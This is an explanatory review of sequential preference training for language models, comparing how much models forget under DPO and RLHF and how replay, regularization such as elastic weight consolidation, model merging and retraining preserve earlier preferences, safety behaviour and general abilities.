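# Model merging, replay and regularization compared for sequential preference training

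## What is sequential preference training, and what would a fair comparison measure?

Sequential preference training trains one language model on several datasets of human preferences in turn, with each run starting from the model the previous run produced. Developers use it to extend a model's behaviour without retraining it from scratch. A company might first train an assistant to give useful answers, then to decline dangerous requests, and then to follow a new rule about medical advice. Each run changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Because the same weights also store what the model learned in earlier runs, later training can undo some of that learning. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and the wider study of training on one dataset after another is known as continual learning.

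### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. Some asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply, which was then counted as the worse one. Many later experiments on forgetting reuse the resulting helpfulness and harmlessness datasets under the name HH-RLHF.

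Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on preference pairs in two steps. The first step trains a reward model, a network that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This step usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if $y_w$ scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

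In the second step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities the model assigns to responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_\theta$ is from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

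Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. They solved this for the reward and obtained $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with $\pi^*$ the best model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss for each pair, averaged over the dataset:

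$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the reward that the model's probabilities imply for a response $y$, with all probabilities conditioned on the same prompt. The difference $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ is the reward margin. It is zero while the model still equals its reference and grows as training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence on each update.

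The reference model matters more when training comes in stages, because someone has to choose which model to use. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, use the model from the end of the previous stage, which they describe as the practical norm. *$\phi$-DPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, treats this choice as a defence against forgetting because it discourages drift from the previous stage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that the divergence constraint enters the loss through the reference model.

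However, the loss covers only the prompts in the new dataset, so this defence does not account for changes on old prompts. *COPR* (2024), which proposes a rival method, also argues on theoretical grounds that widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses always lowers the DPO loss, which weakens the constraint to stay close to the reference model.

Many of these experiments also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights. Bhandari and colleagues train about 84 million parameters this way for a model of 8 billion, roughly 1%. The small matrices take little storage, so a developer can save them after every stage.

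### Why developers train in rounds

One reason to train on preferences in sequence is that as a model improves, its responses stop resembling the ones in old preference pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta ran DPO mainly on the newest batches of data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. New uses also bring new standards. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a general assistant that later has to work in medicine, law or customer service.

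Rules and norms change too. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, lists regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures as reasons for targeted corrections. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates populations in which every person has an AI assistant that holds a picture of that person's values and pulls the person towards it. When social conditions shifted, a pull of constant strength could slow people's adjustment and leave them with outdated values, which the paper calls value lock-in. The simulation's equations are assumptions about personal assistants, so it gives a reason to update models but no evidence on how to train them.

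A team can collect data in rounds without training sequentially. Bai and colleagues updated their assistant roughly weekly, but each time they mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones and trained a new model. This avoids the problem but requires keeping all the data and doing a larger training run each time.

### Forgetting, and four remedies

Suppose a developer trains a model on helpfulness data first and harmlessness data second. After the first run, the model gives full answers to questions about household chemicals. The second dataset rewards refusals of dangerous requests and contains no pair in which a full answer about chemicals is preferred. The model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a chemical. If its score on held-out helpfulness pairs drops, it has forgotten some of what it learned from the first dataset.

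The two goals conflict in practice. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of them scored much worse than chance on the other. When Bhandari and colleagues trained in this order, accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, compared with 50% for the model before any of this training.

A lower score on old data is sometimes desirable. Chen and colleagues separate forgetting, where a behaviour that developers still want gets worse, from conflict, where two norms cannot both hold. If a new policy forbids the assistant from recommending drug doses, a lower score on old pairs that rewarded such recommendations is a success. A fair test of retention must exclude those pairs. Most current methods do not distinguish the two cases.

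Four remedies for forgetting recur in the literature:

- Model merging combines the weights of the newly trained model with those of an older one, most simply by averaging them.
- Experience replay mixes stored examples from earlier datasets into the new training run.
- Regularization penalizes changes to the weights, and its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes most heavily the changes to weights that mattered to earlier training.
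- Full retraining returns to the original starting model and trains it on all the preference data accumulated so far.

### Scoring old and new data together

The standard bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each dataset, the researcher tests the model on every dataset and records the results in a grid, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on dataset $j$ after training on dataset $i$. With $T$ datasets, two summaries follow:

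$$\text{Final average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} \qquad \text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

The final average score is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer is the average change on each earlier dataset between the moment the model learned it and the end of training, and a negative value means forgetting. An invented example with three datasets shows the arithmetic:

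| After training on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 70 | 45 | 52 |
| Harmlessness | 58 | 74 | 54 |
| Honesty | 62 | 70 | 72 |

Helpfulness scored 70 just after it was trained and 62 at the end, a change of −8. Harmlessness fell from 74 to 70, a change of −4. Backward transfer is the mean of these two changes, −6. It excludes honesty, which came last and so had no later training to lower its score. The final average of all three scores is (62 + 70 + 72) / 3 = 68.

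A more cautious method might hardly change the model after the first run. Helpfulness falls from 70 to 69, harmlessness reaches only 50 after its own run and ends at 51, and honesty ends at 55. Backward transfer is zero, which looks perfect, but the final average is only about 58 because the method learned little in the later runs. A developer who skipped those runs would also get zero backward transfer.

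This happens in real experiments. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six preference datasets in turn. L2P, which trains short prompts instead of the model's weights, had a backward transfer of +1.85, against −13.36 for plain sequential training. But it also had the lowest final average of any method, 18.81 against 22.34 for plain sequential training. *COPR* reports a milder case. Removing one part of its training objective improved backward transfer from −0.029 to −0.022, which the paper attributes to the model having learned the current task less well and so having less to lose.

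A comparison therefore also needs the score on each dataset right after the model trains on it. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) reports the average of these scores alongside backward transfer. In the invented table, this average is (70 + 74 + 72) / 3 = 72, and forgetting then lowers the average score by 4 points, to 68.

Papers label their metrics differently, so it is easy to compare the wrong columns. Chen and colleagues use "average performance" for the final average, while Li and colleagues use it for the mean over every stage of training. Some papers measure forgetting from a dataset's best score at any earlier stage rather than from its score just after training on it. In one task order in *COPR*, backward transfer was only −0.006, while forgetting measured from the best earlier score was 0.030.

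The choice of metric for each cell also matters. Bhandari and colleagues record the average reward margin and accuracy, the share of pairs on which the margin is positive. They measure both against the original base model so that the scale stays the same between stages. In one run, the average helpfulness margin roughly doubled after harmlessness training, from 0.622 to 1.230, while accuracy dropped by 9.9 percentage points. This can happen when some pairs gain a lot while many others fall below zero. They took the drop in accuracy as the clearer sign of loss, which seems right.

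Most methods trade retention against new learning. The Pareto front is the set of results where neither retention nor performance on the new data can improve without lowering the other. Chen and colleagues plot a similar trade-off, final average against forgetting, for seven methods tested on ordinary language tasks rather than preferences. O-LoRA forgot least (9.1 points), with an average of 47.9. LFPT5 had the highest average, 50.7, but forgot 14.8 points. TaSL fell between them on both measures. None of the three beats another on both, so all three lie on the front. EWC does worse than all three on both measures, with an average of 30.8 and 28.4 points forgotten.

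Each method has a setting that moves a model along such a trade-off: the newer model's share in merging, the amount of old data in replay, and the size of the penalty in regularization. A comparison at one setting per method may reflect the choice of settings more than the methods. The order of the datasets also matters. In the same test, plain sequential training with LoRA ended with an average of 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in another. A fair comparison would fix the starting model, the data and the training budget, then repeat the training in several orders and at several settings.

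### What a study may mean by "retained"

Researchers who study forgetting may measure how well a model retains earlier preferences, safety behaviour or general abilities. Earlier preferences are the choices recorded in earlier datasets, and researchers usually test them on pairs held out of training or with a reward model. Safety behaviour is how the model responds to harmful requests. General abilities include recalling facts, reasoning and writing code, and researchers test them with benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

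Earlier preferences and safety behaviour overlap when one of the earlier datasets concerns harmlessness, but they are still tested differently. Bhandari and colleagues compare the probabilities a model gives to two fixed responses, without having it write a response. A model can give a refusal a higher probability than one particular harmful reply and still write a different harmful reply when prompted. Success on one preference dataset also doesn't imply safety. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

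General abilities can change independently of preferences. In the same experiments, RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on language benchmarks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they answered without worked examples. The tests also measure different kinds of change. Forgetting on a multiple-choice benchmark usually appears as a right answer turning wrong, whereas a model's preference for one response over another can weaken steadily before the ranking of any pair reverses.

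The remedies are also likely to behave differently across the three because a model acquires most of its general abilities in pre-training, the long first phase on huge amounts of text, and preference datasets contain little of that material. Replaying old preference pairs rehearses old preferences but may not help the model retain other abilities, such as algebra. EWC has a similar limit because it protects the weights that mattered on the data the developer used to estimate importance. Merging needs no such data, but it pulls the model back towards everything the older weights encoded, including any behaviour the new training was meant to remove.

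## How much do models forget when preferences are learned in turn?

Losses range from severe to none, depending largely on which two datasets follow each other. Bhandari and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO on two objectives in turn and used no remedy for forgetting. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders:

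- HH-RLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness pairs drawn from almost entirely different prompts.
- HelpSteer2, with pairs that differ in verbosity or in coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, again with helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, which makes the preference easy to learn.
- UltraFeedback, with instruction following and honesty, two qualities that often appear in the same response.

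In the table below, 50% accuracy means no net change from the original model.

| Dataset | Order of training | First objective: accuracy before and after the second run | First objective: margin before and after the second run | Second objective: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0 → 61.4 | 0.925 → 0.707 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1 → 55.4 | 0.731 → 0.228 | 59.7 |
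| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 4.048 → 3.776 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 | 0.925 → 0.720 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6 → 95.9 | 14.071 → 16.930 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3 → 57.4 | 0.622 → 1.230 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 8.195 → 15.114 | 86.0 |
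| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction following | 82.4 → 84.1 | 5.331 → 13.114 | 87.9 |

In five of the eight runs, accuracy on the first objective fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points. In the other three it rose slightly.

Both HH-RLHF runs ended above the neutral 50%, with harmlessness at 61.4% and helpfulness at 55.4%, so Bhandari and colleagues call the forgetting partial rather than catastrophic. This is accurate but a little generous, because harmlessness kept about two thirds of its gain (11.4 of 17.0 points) and helpfulness kept only about one third (5.4 of 16.1).

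The earlier helpfulness training still made a difference. Helpfulness accuracy was 55.4% when helpfulness training came before harmlessness training, but 38.1% after harmlessness training alone. *OrthAlign* (2025) reports a similar conflict on other data, where DPO on harmlessness alone cut the model's helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%. Models also learn the second objective less well. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness reached 66.1% when trained first but only 57.8% when trained second.

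On UltraFeedback, there was little to forget because the instruction-following and honesty preferences were much the same. After training on instruction following alone, the model already scored 84.3% on honesty pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model retained the strong harmlessness preference after helpfulness training, but when the order was reversed, it partly lost the weaker helpfulness preference.

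Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the objectives relate and how strong each preference signal is. That seems plausible, but training length also varied, from about 60 steps for a HelpSteer2 run to 875 for an UltraFeedback run. They also used one model, LoRA and one random seed, and stopped after two datasets. LifeAlign's results over six datasets suggest that longer sequences may cause more forgetting.

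### Gains and losses behind the averages

A stable average can hide large changes on individual pairs, so Bhandari and colleagues compared a second margin for each test pair before and after the second run. This margin is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, this margin rose on 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs even though the average fell. When helpfulness was trained second, the margin rose on 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs. On UltraFeedback, the averages rose, but about a fifth of the pairs did not improve.

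When the model learned harmlessness after helpfulness, the quarter of pairs it had been most confident about after the first run lost the most margin (0.093 on average), while the least confident quarter barely changed. Some of this could be chance, because pairs with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time. On UltraFeedback, however, the most confident quarter gained the most, by 0.805 in one training order and 1.027 in the other. A developer who cares about a particular norm therefore needs test pairs for that norm, since the overall score may not show its loss.

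A new objective may cause forgetting by pushing the weights in the opposite direction from the old one. Bhandari and colleagues compared the two directions during the second run and found averages between −0.007 and +0.028, on a scale where −1 means opposite and 0 means perpendicular. They suggest that forgetting comes instead from gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of old data. But the test is weak evidence against direct conflict. With so many trainable weights, two unrelated directions will almost always be close to perpendicular, and even a small opposing component could matter over many steps.

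### Safety training in agents

Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses, so their results don't show how a model behaves when it acts for itself. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. For example, a model asked to change a patient's medication dose could do so without checking the records. A second model scores each attempt for safety and helpfulness.

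Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first on safety and then on helpfulness, and tested them on tasks held out of training. The measure of persistence was

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H \text{ only})}{\text{Safety}(S \text{ only}) - \text{Safety}(H \text{ only})}$$

where $S$ stands for safety training and $H$ for helpfulness training. By this measure, 84% of the safety gain survived.

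The formula gives higher figures than a comparison with the original model because its baseline is a model trained only on the competing objective. For the HH-RLHF accuracies above, it gives 78% for harmlessness and 62% for helpfulness, compared with the two thirds and one third calculated earlier. The gap between the two studies is therefore smaller than the gap between 84% and one third.

Models trained on safety before helpfulness ended up safer but less helpful than models trained on helpfulness alone. Across all of Plaut's training arrangements, safer models tended to be less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$, so a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation). Training on both objectives at once, the nearest equivalent to full retraining, fell on the same line, so full retraining is not guaranteed to satisfy both objectives, even with all the data.

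### General abilities after instruction tuning and DPO

The choice of training method makes a large difference to how much general ability a model loses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with instruction tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They adapted seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters to legal or medical work and compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, default behaviour such as refusals and answer length, and reliability in following instructions. They include some safety behaviour but no earlier preference datasets.

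Instruction tuning caused the most damage in both domains. In the main experiments its learning rate was five times DPO's, which might have explained the gap. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. Instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average, while DPO lowered them by 2.71% and 2.43% in two versions, one matched and one not.

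In the main experiments, DPO improved scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, more than instruction tuning did for five of the seven models, so it did not simply learn less.

Some losses were larger than the small average. DPO lowered performance across languages by about 9% in some models. It also made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, by 1.1% for the Qwen family and 7.1% for the Llama family. The drop in refusals may matter more than the average to a developer concerned with safety.

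DPO can also restore behaviour that instruction tuning has damaged. In the Llama models, instruction tuning reduced answers' coverage of the expected content by 14.1%, but a further DPO stage raised it to 4.8% above the original level. The deficit in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Part of this recovery may come from the set-up. Thede and colleagues used the original model as the DPO reference even after instruction tuning, so the training objective favoured a return towards it. Bhandari and colleagues used the previous stage's model as the reference, which does not have this effect. Thede and colleagues' DPO data also contained about 60% general examples, which could have retrained the lost behaviour directly.

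DPO also did limited harm to general abilities in other reports. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a training pipeline with two successive DPO stages, found DPO much more robust to forgetting than simple supervised training, even when the supervised data included general examples. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a DPO stage accounted for about a ninth of the total drop on six general benchmarks, and an earlier stage of continued pre-training caused the rest. However, half of the DPO data was replay, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of replay.

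### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for such differences between training methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with different settings. They used either supervised fine-tuning, the general method behind instruction tuning, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers among the model's own outputs. They then compared the Pareto fronts of the two methods.

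Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost older abilities in the process, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

One explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task from those of the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less. Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts, by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods equally, so in the ideal case the failures disappear and the ratio between A and B stays the same, giving 80% A and 20% B. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\log(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$. A supervised dataset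 that shows only method B would push the model towards 100% B. At that point it would also always succeed, but with a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the correct labels that required the least divergence, the model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

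In the image experiment, changes in the weights, scaled by each weight's importance to the earlier task, accounted for only 58% of the variation. The regularization method EWC penalizes a quantity of this kind. The result suggests that protecting important weights is an indirect way to protect behaviour, though a weak predictor can still make a useful penalty.

Later experiments provide stronger evidence for the benefit of training on a model's own outputs than for the role of divergence. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions and measured its accuracy on other tasks, including safety tests. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that accuracy by 27.8 points, while GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by 3.4. But they found that greater divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating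 Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting increased with divergence on one dataset but often decreased with it on another, though each correlation was based on only six runs.

### Does the explanation extend to preference pairs?

Like supervised fine-tuning, DPO normally trains on fixed responses, many of which the current model did not write. Its rejected responses and reference model might still offer some protection against forgetting.

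Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from rejected responses reduces forgetting. They trained a model with SimPO, a preference method that has no reference model, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers to science questions. The resulting model forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. A model trained by reinforcement learning on only its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO, so learning from rejected responses does not seem to be what prevents forgetting.

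They did not test DPO, so DPO's reference model may explain why it did better in *CapTrack*. There, GRPO lowered scores by about 4% on average, about as much as DPO did. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference to GRPO in most settings. But GRPO trains on the model's own outputs and tends to stay close to the starting model anyway, so a penalty could still matter when training on fixed data.

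Low forgetting may also mean that little changed. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on another model's responses caused no catastrophic forgetting but improved scores by at most 1.7 points.

Training on fresh data might reduce forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the model generated new training responses before each pass through the data, but generating them only once, at the start, was not enough. Collecting new preference pairs from the current model before each round might have a similar benefit, although these experiments did not measure whether models retained earlier preferences.

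### How much is left for a remedy to recover?

In the three runs where accuracy on the first objective did not fall, merging, replay and regularization have no lost accuracy to recover and may slow learning of the second objective. The methods would probably perform about equally well on those datasets, even if they differ on others.

Even the largest loss, 10.7 points, leaves limited room to distinguish between remedies. Each HH-RLHF test used 1,000 pairs, so sampling alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points when accuracy is near 55%. If one remedy recovered half the loss and another recovered two thirds, their scores would differ by less than 2 points, too little for a single run to separate them reliably. A useful comparison needs objectives that conflict, several random seeds and preferably more test pairs.

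The same difficulty applies to general abilities, which DPO typically reduces by only a few percent. Thede and colleagues focused their merging experiments on instruction-tuned models because those had forgotten the most. Greater forgetting makes differences between remedies easier to see, but the remedies may not rank the same way under DPO.

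## How does each method hold on to earlier preferences?

Replay keeps some of the examples from earlier training, regularization keeps the old weights, merging keeps one or more older models, and full retraining keeps all the data.

In the formulas below, $A$ is the earlier preference dataset and $B$ is the new one. $L_A(\theta)$ and $L_B(\theta)$ are the average losses, such as the DPO loss, on $A$ and $B$ for a model with weights $\theta$. The original model has weights $\theta_0$. Training it on $A$ gives weights $\theta_A$, and further training on $B$ without merging, replay or regularization gives $\theta_B$.

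### Replay

Plain experience replay adds stored pairs from $A$ to the training on $B$. The developer saves a sample of $A$ in a replay buffer $\mathcal{M}$ and minimizes

$$L_B(\theta) + w\,L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the average loss on the buffer and $w$ sets how much the old pairs count. Each training step draws one batch from $B$ and one from the buffer, computes the gradient of the weighted sum (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Many implementations fix the share of old pairs in each batch instead of $w$. A share of 10% corresponds to $w = 0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11.

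With DPO, each replayed pair also needs a reference model. If the reference is the model from the end of the previous stage, every old pair starts the new run with a margin of zero. Replay then pushes that margin up as though the pair were new, which tends to strengthen the old preference. If the reference is the original model, a pair the model has already learned starts with a large margin and has little effect until the margin shrinks, so replay comes closer to preserving the preference.

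Dark experience replay stores the old model's outputs as well as the examples. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, began with an ideal objective: the loss on the new data plus the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on all the old inputs. Most of those inputs are no longer available, so a buffer stands in for them. They also replaced the divergence with a squared distance between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

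$$L_B(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[\|z - h_\theta(x)\|^2\right]$$

Here $z$ stands for the stored logits, $h_\theta(x)$ for the current model's logits on the same input, and $\lambda$ for how strongly training pulls the current logits toward the stored ones.

Suppose the old model refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, gives a partial answer 25% of the time and answers fully 5% of the time. Plain supervised replay of a stored refusal pushes the refusal rate towards 100%. Dark experience replay pushes the rate back towards 70% and also restores the balance between partial and full answers.

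Buzzega and colleagues saved logits throughout training, so some came from a model that had not yet learned the task well. Their variant DER++ compensates by adding the ordinary loss on stored examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models and avoided this problem by saving logits only from the finished safety-trained model. Each buffer entry holds an unsafe prompt, a refusal and the model's logits for that refusal.

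A-GEM uses the buffer to correct updates instead of training on it directly. At each step, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, compute a gradient $g$ on the new batch and a gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a random batch from the buffer. If the product $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, a small step on the new data will not raise the old loss, so the update goes ahead. If the product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

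$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, $g = (1,-2)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1,1)$ have a dot product of −1. The corrected gradient is $(1.5,-1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a small step along it leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

GEM, the earlier method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, constrains the loss on each earlier dataset separately. A-GEM constrains only the average loss across them, which is much faster to compute but allows the loss on one dataset to rise if the loss on another falls. If a developer puts helpfulness and honesty pairs in one buffer, the model could therefore become somewhat less honest without triggering a correction.

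### Penalties on changing the model

The simplest penalty charges for the squared distance from the old weights:

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this L2 penalty to protect general abilities during RLHF, along with an L1 version that penalizes absolute differences. Both treat every weight alike, so a penalty strong enough to protect the few weights that matter most to $A$ also restricts weights that $A$ barely uses and $B$ may need.

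Elastic weight consolidation addresses this by giving each weight its own penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights:

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

The developer trains on $A$, uses $A$'s data to estimate the importance $F_i$ of each weight, and then trains on $B$ with the penalty. The last step doesn't need $A$'s data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to work because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for $B$ probably lies near $\theta_A$. On a sequence of image tasks, a uniform L2 penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC reduced forgetting without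 this problem.

The penalty comes from approximating the old loss. At the end of training on $A$, the gradient of $L_A$ is close to zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion around $\theta_A$ has no linear term:

$$L_A(\theta) \approx L_A(\theta_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_A)^\top H_A\,(\theta-\theta_A)$$

The Hessian $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. Adding this expression to $L_B$ gives a substitute for training on both datasets. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) describes the penalty as a local approximation of the old loss.

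Two simplifications turn the expression into EWC. The first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives and is never negative. The other keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, with one number for each weight, because a full matrix for a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries. The diagonal Fisher information is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

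evaluated at $\theta_A$. A weight has high Fisher information if a small change to it has a large effect on the output probabilities.

The inner average is over the model's own outputs $y$. Many implementations instead use the answer recorded in the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the empirical Fisher gives almost no weight to examples the model already fits well, even though later training can still make the model forget them.

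The effect is easy to see with preference pairs. For DPO, the output is the choice between two responses, and the model makes the recorded choice with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. The two versions of the Fisher give each pair these contributions:

$$\text{Standard: } p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 \qquad \text{Empirical: } (1-p)^2\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

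At a margin of zero, the factor in front is 0.25 in both the standard and empirical versions. At a margin of 4, where $p$ is about 0.98, it falls to 0.018 in the standard version and 0.0003 in the empirical one. EWC with the empirical Fisher therefore gives the least protection to the preferences the model has learned best. This could matter in practice, since Bhandari and colleagues found that the most confident helpfulness pairs lost the most margin in one of their runs. If the model gives a wrong label a very low probability, the empirical factor is close to 1, so annotators' mistakes can dominate the importance estimate.

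Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's output, plus a small constant for stability. For a preference pair, this roughly cancels the factor $(1-p)^2$, so confident and uncertain pairs count about equally. The change raised accuracy by 2 points over EWC on an image benchmark, but Wiest did not test it on preference data.

EWC needs a further correction once there are three datasets. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a new penalty after each dataset, centred on the weights at that point. But the weights after the second dataset already reflect the penalty for the first, so, as Huszár points out, this counts the first dataset twice. If the three datasets have quadratic losses with equal curvature, full retraining would end at the average of their optima, giving each a share of one third. EWC with separate penalties of equal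 strength gives the first, second and third datasets shares of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Huszár's version restores equal shares by using a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, with the Fisher estimates of all earlier datasets added together.

The KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs instead of its weights:

$$L_B(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_A}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

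The KL penalty is already part of RLHF, here with $\theta_A$ as the reference model. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix (Matena and Raffel, 2021, *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*). A KL penalty is therefore roughly EWC with the full Fisher matrix, continually updated.

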